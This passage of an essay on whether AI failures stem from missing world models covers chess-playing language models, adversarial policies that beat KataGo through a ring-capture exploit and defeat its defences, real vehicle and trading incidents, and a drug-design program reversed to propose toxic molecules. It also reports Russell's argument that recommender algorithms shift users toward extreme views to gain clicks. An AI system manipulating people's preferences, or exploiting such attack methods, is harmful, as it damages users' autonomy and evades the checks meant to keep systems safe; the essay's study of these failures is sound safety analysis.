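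The planets' state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers compared the network with a program that had direct access to these numbers. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

They also trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, and had software search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The right answer is

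$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the distance does not appear. When the researchers repeated the search with the program that had the true state, they got Newton's law every time.

One possible objection is that a planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so positions alone reveal almost nothing about the mass, which the force depends on. The researchers partly addressed this objection. For the formula search, they gave the network two true force values from every test system, enough to work out the missing constant. In a separate run, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula still came out wrong.

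A small test of three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor results. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet with force values for ten of them, and the models had to supply the other values. But the prompt did not label the values as forces. A physicist might also fail to recognize them, so the test is weak evidence about whether the models understood gravity.

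Whether the orbit network has a world model depends on the definition. It meets most of the reinforcement learning definition because it predicts the next state very accurately, though nothing in the orbits it predicts responds to actions. It has nothing like the physics engine that Marcus has in mind. Its forecasts would be enough for avoiding a collision with a planet, but probably not for working out what would happen if somebody doubled the mass of the sun.

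The 2025 study's Othello results also show that one probe can't establish whether a network has a world model. On the inductive bias scores, a transformer trained on Othello did no better than one with random starting weights. But when the researchers trained both to report which player had more discs on the board, the Othello-trained network was right 96% of the time and the other 75%, so the first had clearly learned something about the board that carried over to a new task.

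### Illegal chess moves

Marcus's favourite evidence against language models comes from chess. In 2025, ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a reader's game. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 illegally moved a pawn that was shielding its king from check. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus argues that a language model can copy the opening from the many games in its training data, but has no internal model of the board to rely on once the game reaches unfamiliar positions.

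If he is right, illegal moves should become more common as positions become stranger. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with 1,500 positions. A third had come up at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers made another third by playing ten random moves for each side. For the rest, they placed pieces at random, which gives valid positions that would almost never arise in play.

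In familiar positions, Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move 0.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 2.2% of the time. These rates rose to 8.2% and 17% after random play, and to 51.6% and 72% with scattered pieces. GPT-5 also failed in at least 70% of the scattered positions. The rules are the same in every position, so a system that had properly learned them should not have this trouble. The result supports Marcus's prediction quite well.

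This finding needs qualifying, because Pleiss and colleagues ran these tests with the models' reasoning at its lowest setting. When they retested GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, its average loss in scattered positions fell to 299 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). They counted every illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, so at most 30% of those moves can have been illegal. GPT-5 produced about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each scattered position, five times as many as for a familiar one. GPT-5 can evidently do much of what Marcus wants a built-in board to do by working the position out in writing, but slowly and with mistakes.

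Nearly half of Claude's "illegal moves" were answers in faulty chess notation, although the general pattern held when the researchers scored the moves in a different notation. The models also received the whole position as text each time, so their mistakes came from misreading the position or misapplying the rules, not from forgetting earlier moves. Losing track of a long game is a separate problem, and it persisted in July 2026 according to *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post with a summary of results from the site ChessBench. Claude wrote the summary, which attributes illegal moves to a poor internal model of the board. This diagnosis is again an inference from the moves.

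The newer models are far better at chess than the ones Marcus started with. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 96% of puzzles that required checkmate in one move. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, solved 8%. The chat version of GPT-5, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 44%.

Failing harder chess puzzles is not evidence that a model lacks an internal representation of the board. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests the ability to find the single best move in positions that appear nowhere else. At its release in December, no leading model reached 40%. Two of the five experienced human players who tried a sample scored 40% and 47%, although they surely knew where the pieces were.

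### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, about words and pictures, and measured how consistently models answer them. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variations that have different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

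On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variations in a family of questions, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Weaker models did much worse. For one, the share of families it got right at least once in four tries was 80 percentage points higher than the share it got right every time.

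For the top models, the drop is about what chance would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. If there had been a few families of question that these models could not answer, their mistakes would have been concentrated there and the consistency score would have stayed closer to 97%. But the five best models got every family right at least once in four tries, so they can answer all of these kinds of question and occasionally get one wrong. Those errors don't look like the result of a missing concept of mugs or steam. A machine that has to answer thousands of such questions a day would still make mistakes daily.

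About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial puzzles in pictures, similarly found that misreading or misreconstructing the image was the most common kind of error, ahead of faulty reasoning.

In one sense, a misread picture should count as a missing world model, because the system's record of the scene is wrong. But a better grasp of how mugs behave would not help a system that miscounts them. The difference matters for safety because the two failures need different repairs, one to the system's vision and the other to its model of physics. The exam's error rates also can't be used to estimate how often systems fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising a failure on them would be.

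### Beating a superhuman Go program

Programs with the rules built in do not make illegal moves. When Pleiss and colleagues ran the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on their 1,500 positions, it made none, even with the pieces scattered at random. This is a clear benefit of the explicit world models Marcus recommends. The engine's average loss did rise from about 4 centipawns in its best category to 54 in its worst, though this may be partly because the stranger positions were harder. Experiments on Go show that such a program can make serious mistakes even with the rules built in.

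In Go, two players place stones on a grid, try to surround territory, and capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. The free program KataGo plays far better than any human. It combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. The search applies the exact rules, so it predicts the next position correctly for any move it considers. By the reinforcement-learning definition, its world model has no error.

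Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Their first successful attack, in 2022, exploited the scoring. The attacking program got KataGo to pass, which can end the game, while a few of the attacker's stones were still inside KataGo's territory. Human players would have treated those stones as captured, but they did not count as captured under the formal rules used in the experiment, so KataGo lost. Go players complained that this was a technicality.

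The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in that way and trained the attacker again. This time it learned to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then gradually surround the ring from outside. KataGo could rescue the ring for much of this time, but it plays elsewhere until it loses the ring and the game. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo ran ten million steps of search before each move. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

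KataGo's model of the board was complete and correct, and the danger to the ring followed from the position and the rules. The failure was in the network's learned judgement, which treated the ring as safe. Since that judgement also determines which continuations the search examines, the search spent little effort on the lines that would have revealed the danger. If we stretch "world model" to include the judgement that a group of stones will survive, which is a prediction about the future, then KataGo's model was faulty. But new information about the rules or the board could not have fixed it.

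Attempts to repair it have had limited success. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences and trained new attackers against each:

- KataGo's developers had added examples of ring positions to its training. A new attacker won 91% of games against the resulting version.
- The researchers alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training a fresh attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds of defence, a final attacker still won 81% of games.
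- They replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in quite a different way. An attacker won 78% of games against it.

The defended programs generally coped well with attacks they had trained against but lost to new ones, some of which were variations on the same ring. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a system safe by patching each weakness as it turns up, especially since Go has simple rules, a fully visible board and plenty of training data.

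Results from attacks overstate the danger of ordinary use. KataGo had played an enormous number of games before anyone noticed that it mishandled rings, because a sensible opponent has little reason to build one. Its 97% loss rate against an opponent looking for that weakness is a poor guide to how often the weakness would matter in ordinary play. The figure is more relevant to a spam filter or a guardrail, which people try to get past.

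### Unreliable is not the same as harmful

Average scores on familiar tasks were a poor guide to reliability in most of these experiments. The shortest-route network looked more than 99% reliable until it faced detours, and KataGo looked unbeatable until people searched for ways to beat it. Unusual situations have also caused trouble for driverless cars, and finding out how a system will behave in them requires testing it in them. Knowing whether the system has an internal model is useful but doesn't replace the test, as the random-walk network and KataGo showed in opposite ways.

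These experiments measured illegal moves, impossible turns, wrong formulas, miscounted mugs and lost games, but not harm. A route scores as valid if every turn exists on the map, even if it leads a taxi through a flooded underpass. An impossible turn scores as a failure, although a driver told to turn onto a street that doesn't exist would probably just drive on. The systems in these experiments weren't connected to anything, and the damage a system does depends on what people connect it to and what safeguards check its output before it takes effect.

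## Investigations of failures in hospitals and on the road

Experiments on trained networks can reveal a gap in what a system represents, but investigations of real failures can also show whether such a gap hurt anyone. Investigators have had vehicle logs, design documents and, in one medical case, the rules a program had learned. In three of the four cases below, the system's record of its surroundings lacked something important. These cases are the best evidence for the view that AI is unsafe because it lacks reliable world models.

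### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, because home treatment saves money and hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of rating a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method.

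Another program in the project learned rules that people could read. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that when he asked the project's doctors about this, they considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

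The program could not represent that treatment was keeping these patients alive. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, that 20% would die without it, and that 10% of other patients die. Hospital records include only the 5% and 10% rates, so a program trained on them rates asthmatic patients as being at lower risk. If a hospital then used those ratings to decide whom to send home, it would take away the treatment that had made the prediction true, and the death rate among asthmatic patients would rise towards 20%. This change in treatment is an intervention in Richens and Everitt's sense.

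Nobody was hurt, because the researchers found the rule before any patient's care depended on it. They were sure the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers decided to use logistic regression on patients instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing a single number.

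Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a method that is accurate but still readable, because it adds up separate contributions from each feature of a patient and from a few pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, and each $x_j$ is a feature such as age or temperature. A doctor can look at each $f_j$ as a graph. If a patient's risk would otherwise be 10%, a feature with $f_j(x_j) = 1$ raises it to 23%.

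The new model found the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Patients with no recorded result for one blood test got a lower risk score, apparently because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. The model had learned much about doctors' habits but could not distinguish their effects from the effects of disease, so its predictions could go wrong if those habits changed.

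The rule is direct evidence that the causal fact was missing. It is less clear that adding the fact would have prevented the harm. The programs' objective was to predict deaths in the hospital records, and they did this well. Even a program with a perfect model of intensive care would score best by rating asthmatic patients as low risk, because most of those in the records survived. To be safe for triage, it would have to predict what would happen to each patient if the hospital sent that patient home. The records can't be used to work this out if nearly all asthmatic patients received intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care at random to find out. The causal knowledge would have helped only if the researchers had also changed the objective.

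People prevented the harm by reading the rule and recognising it as dangerous. The later model makes this easier because a doctor can delete or redraw its graph for asthma. On these records it was slightly more accurate than less readable methods such as random forests. But Caruana and colleagues warn that their model is still "based on correlation". The causal knowledge came from the doctors, who had to notice that a graph looked wrong.

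### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the sensors were working and that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

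The software kept an explicit model of its surroundings, a virtual scene that it updated continually. It gave each object a position, a class (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other") and a predicted path. It predicted the path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded that object's earlier positions.

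| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
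| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The woman was crossing the road throughout this time. A short series of her positions would have shown that she was moving sideways, but the software kept discarding it. The software never classed her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even if it had classed her as one, it would not have assumed that she meant to cross. It would have had to predict this from her speed, which required keeping her in the same class for long enough.

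The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and it then held off braking for a full second. Uber had programmed this delay for any emergency that called for hard braking, because it was worried about false alarms. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. By that point, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision. In such cases, the car was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually after the delay, but not to brake hard to make the impact less severe.

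If the car had instead braked at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software predicted the collision, and the brakes had come on as quickly as Uber later allowed, I estimate roughly that it would have reached her at about 23 mph. The extra time might also have let her get further across. The software's model was accurate enough to justify braking in that final second, but a rule that Uber had written prevented the car from doing so.

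The operator was in the driver's seat to deal with this kind of failure. Video from inside the car shows that for about a third of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before the crash and did not look up until one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

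The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. Further contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation department. The board dealt with the changing classifications separately from the probable cause and contributing factors, in a finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations.

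Uber's software had no lasting record of one person moving across the road, a problem similar to the one Marcus complains about in language models. But the software had a separate scene model with human-designed rules, which is broadly the kind of system he recommends. One of those rules was to discard an object's history. An explicit world model can therefore have the same defect that Marcus expects from systems without one.

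Better tracking would probably have prevented the crash. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. That version also correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of better tracking.

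Several other precautions might have worked without any of these changes. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it switched to one so that it could run more cars.

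Uber knew the fact its software was missing, that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the company used motorised dummies to train them for these encounters. Uber's cars had also driven the same route about 50,000 times. The company knew enough to make the software safer, or to limit testing until it had done so.

### The Cruise taxi that moved off with a person underneath

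On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove another 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise commissioned a technical review of the crash from the engineering consultancy Exponent and published a partly redacted version, together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from both documents. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that the documents show Cruise in the best possible light.

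The taxi's software had identified the woman correctly and started tracking her 38 seconds before the taxi hit her. About two seconds before the Nissan struck her, the software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either one would get in the taxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. The taxi held its speed after the Nissan hit her, and the software then lost track of her for much of the next two seconds. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided her, but the software sent the braking command about half a second later.

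Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. People typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, which would have been too late. Koopman objects that the industry promotes these cars for their fast reactions and then judges them against a human who could not have reacted in time. He also points out that the taxi sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

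The software then wrongly calculated that the woman had hit the side of the taxi, when she had been in front of it. Its estimate of her position was inaccurate, partly because the car's body hid her from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If the software had identified the collision correctly, the taxi would have made an emergency stop. Instead, it began a manoeuvre to pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop.

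The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved again. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi reached 7.7 mph before one of its wheels began slipping against her body. The software treated the slip as a malfunction and stopped the taxi. Koopman notes that the taxi could otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

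This case fits the missing-model view best of the four. In its review for Cruise, Exponent identified the false detection of a side impact as the root cause of the taxi's second movement and found no contributing hardware or software faults. The components worked as designed but used false information about where the woman was. Correct information would probably have prevented the dragging without any change to the taxi's objective or powers, because Cruise had already programmed an emergency stop for that situation. Koopman also lists the difficulty of building "an accurate world model of a post-collision scenario" among the technical problems.

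Cruise's error was different from Uber's. When Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision, it treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent therefore found that the unstable classification of the woman did not contribute to the taxi's second movement. The software had no similar precaution for uncertainty about where she was.

A more cautious rule could have prevented the dragging even with the faulty model. The software had registered a collision with something it had to treat as a person, which was reason enough to stay put until somebody checked. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote help after any detected collision. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the taxi to clear the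 road quickly because stranded robotaxis had been criticized so much for blocking traffic. If so, Cruise had also made a choice about which risk mattered more. The malfunction check that ended the dragging measured only wheel speeds and had no information about people.

Koopman also argues that Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early, because a person in the taxi could have stopped it. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day, but they did not point it out. California then suspended the company's permits. Cruise later updated the software and filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

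### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until children have finished getting on or off. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly failed to do this. Schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

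Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 (Wilson 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The company said it had finished installing the remedy, a software update, on 17 November. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The number of incidents also depends on how often the cars met school buses and how closely people were watching, so this doesn't prove that the update was useless. St-Pierre reports that Waymo says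 it has received no school bus citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

It is also unclear whether the cars lacked an accurate world model or the right rule. A robotaxi has to constantly track other road users and predict their movements, and Reuters describes the original defect as one that could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. The software had therefore probably detected the bus, or at least something that called for caution. It may then have lost track of the lights or the stop arm, much as Cruise's software lost track of the pedestrian, which would be a failure of the world model. Or it may have identified the signals correctly but treated the bus like an ordinary stop sign, where a driver stops, looks and goes. In that case, its model of the street could have been accurate while its rule was wrong. It could also have predicted, perhaps correctly,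 that nobody was about to cross.

The three explanations call for different repairs. Better perception would help if the software had lost the signals, but it wouldn't fix a rule that lets the car go too soon. A world model might help the car understand that it has to wait because a child may run out from behind the bus, but plenty of human drivers understand this and pass stopped buses anyway. To follow a rule to stay put while the lights are flashing, the car must detect the lights reliably, but it doesn't need to represent the reason for the law. Waymo could also keep its cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day, which would work whichever explanation is right.

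### Reasoning about the unexpected

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, thinks driverless cars have a more basic problem than individual defects. In a 2023 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, she argued that their statistical estimates are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. A driving system learns from large amounts of data to estimate what is in front of it and what will happen next. When something unfamiliar happens, a person can reason about the context and about things they can't see. Cummings argued that neither driverless cars nor language models can do this.

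The Cruise crash, which happened a few months later, fits her argument well. Few drivers have seen a car throw a pedestrian into their lane, but anyone who did would know she was still nearby, even if they lost sight of her. The taxi's software did not infer this. The shortest-route network that could not recover from an unexpected turn had a milder version of the same problem. Tempe is a less convincing example, because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and Uber could have designed its car to handle this without giving it any general ability to reason.

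Driverless car companies reply by citing their safety records. In 2025, Waymo researchers published an analysis of 56.7 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road after the dragging by calling the crash "extremely rare" and pointing to the company's overall record.

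Waymo's figures and Cummings's argument could both be right. A self-driving car can avoid many of the ordinary crashes caused by drunk, distracted or sleeping drivers without being able to reason about strange ones. In Exponent's comparison, for example, a human driver would probably also have hit the woman in San Francisco, but an alert one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

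A system with a good safety record can also have a serious defect. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. No one could have predicted from those numbers that the software would lose track of a woman walking across the road. Waymo's record deserves much more weight because it covers far more driving and the cars had no safety operator to intervene. But Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each traffic death, so Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to show much about fatal crashes.

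If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, a system can understand the street less well than people do and still drive more safely. People understand pedestrians, bicycles and school buses far better than any of these cars do, but that understanding is little help to a driver who isn't looking at the road. Uber's operator would have recognized that a woman was crossing in front of her if she had been looking.

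## Narrow systems that did harm while working as designed

Uber's and Cruise's software was supposed to keep track of people but lost track of them. Other systems can do damage even though they were never built to track people, and these systems are the strongest support for the opposing view. Three examples are a program that designs molecules, one that sends orders to stock exchanges, and the programs that choose what people see on social media.

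The phrase "working as designed" fits some of these systems better than others. The molecule program did exactly what its users asked. The social media programs mostly do what their owners want, and the harm is a side effect. The trading program followed its code, but its owner had forgotten that some of the code was there.

### A drug-design program with its score reversed

Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues look for new medicines with a program that proposes molecules and scores them. A molecule normally loses points if the program predicts that it will be toxic. In an experiment published in 2022, the researchers reversed this, so that predicted toxicity earned points. In under six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of research on cancer drugs, notes that these molecules included known chemical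 weapons as well as new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

The change was like re-sorting a website's list of restaurants to show the worst hygiene ratings first instead of the best, which requires no new information.

The experiment hurt nobody, and the researchers did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. The review argues that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many candidates the search then finds. It also argues that the hazard does not depend on whether each prediction is right. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof. The researchers later briefed the White House's science office, according to Scientific American's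 *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

The program represented what plausible molecules look like and how a molecule's structure relates to its predicted toxicity. It did not represent patients, soldiers or laws, but it did represent the fact that matters most for safety, that a given molecule is probably poisonous, and the search depended on it. If its toxicity predictions had been no better than guesses, reversing the score would have produced a list of more or less random molecules. Better predictions that help a drug company avoid poisons would also help an attacker find them.

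The danger came from what the user wanted and how well the program could provide it, so more understanding of the same kind would have made the outcome worse. A program that could also simulate a human body would rank its candidates more accurately, whether the user wanted harmful candidates or safe ones.

Marcus could fairly object that this is misuse, whereas his complaint is about systems that break the rules their makers give them. The molecule program broke no rule. The case therefore counts against the claim that missing world models are the root of the whole AI safety problem, unless "AI safety" excludes misuse, but not against the weaker claim that they cause many or even most failures. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that misuse should be included, because an expert with bad intentions needs only a model with strong abilities in one dangerous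 field, though it accepts that some other risks, such as humans losing control of AI, depend on general intelligence.

### Knight Capital's order router

In 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August, one of its programs bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

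The program was a router. It received customers' orders, which Knight called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. The trouble began with an old routine in the router called Power Peg:

1. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded for each parent order, and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using the routine in 2003 but left it on its servers.
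2. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.
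5. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a count to tell it when to stop.

Only 212 parent orders reached the faulty routine, but they led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors traded at distorted prices, which helped some and hurt others. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

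Engineers had written the router's rules by hand, and it had learned nothing from data. The harm depended on the router's speed, its direct connection to the market, and the lack of any adequate check on what it sent, rather than on how it reached its decisions. A trained network in the same position could therefore do the same damage. Because investigators could read the code, they could identify the missing fact exactly, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

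The router represented the orders it had received and the shares available at various exchanges, but Power Peg lacked the number of shares it had already traded. With that number, it would have stopped each order at the right point, even with the same objective and powers. By the three questions, then, the missing fact caused the loss. A running total is a persistent record that the program updates as it trades, so it is a tiny example of the explicit model that Marcus recommends. The Knight case supports his side on this point, although people more often use it to show that machines can do harm without understanding.

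However, it gives him little reason to recommend anything more than a counter. To stop trading, the router needed only a record that the parent orders were complete, not a representation of companies, investors or money. Another part of Knight's system had that record but did not pass it to the router. A program that understood markets but kept no running total of the shares it had already bought or sold would also have gone on trading.

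Knight's staff understood markets, but that understanding did not help them much. Before trading opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up but could not quickly find its source. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the flag to switch on Power Peg on those servers too.

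Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million ten months earlier in an incident that fits the missing-model view better. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate price quotes on Monday morning, so the system's record of the market was false. Knight responded with changes aimed mostly at that system, such as adding a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised the company for not asking whether it could stop mistaken orders from any system, whatever the cause, for example with an automatic trading halt.

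### Russell's argument about recommendation algorithms

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks social media has already shown what a simple system with a bad objective can do. The New Statesman reported that in his first BBC Reith Lecture, in December 2021, he said the algorithms that select posts and videos have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history. According to Computing's *Social media*, he also said of the algorithms, "They don't even know that humans exist or have minds."

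Russell argues that an algorithm can get more clicks by changing what people like than by showing them what they already like. In his account, people with more extreme views are more predictable, and an algorithm can get more clicks from a predictable person. An algorithm that tries different things and keeps what earns clicks will therefore learn to push people towards extremes, and it needs no concept of a person to do this.

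Suppose a woman clicks on 5% of the moderate posts she sees and 4% of the extreme ones, but would click on 8% of extreme posts after seeing 100 of them. Over 1,000 posts, an algorithm that shows her only moderate posts will get about 50 clicks. One that shows her only extreme posts will get about 76, with 4 from the first 100 posts and 72 from the other 900. An algorithm that maximises total clicks will therefore show her the extreme posts, which will change her tastes. If it maximised only the next click, it would show her moderate posts, because 5% is more than 4%, and her tastes would stay the same.

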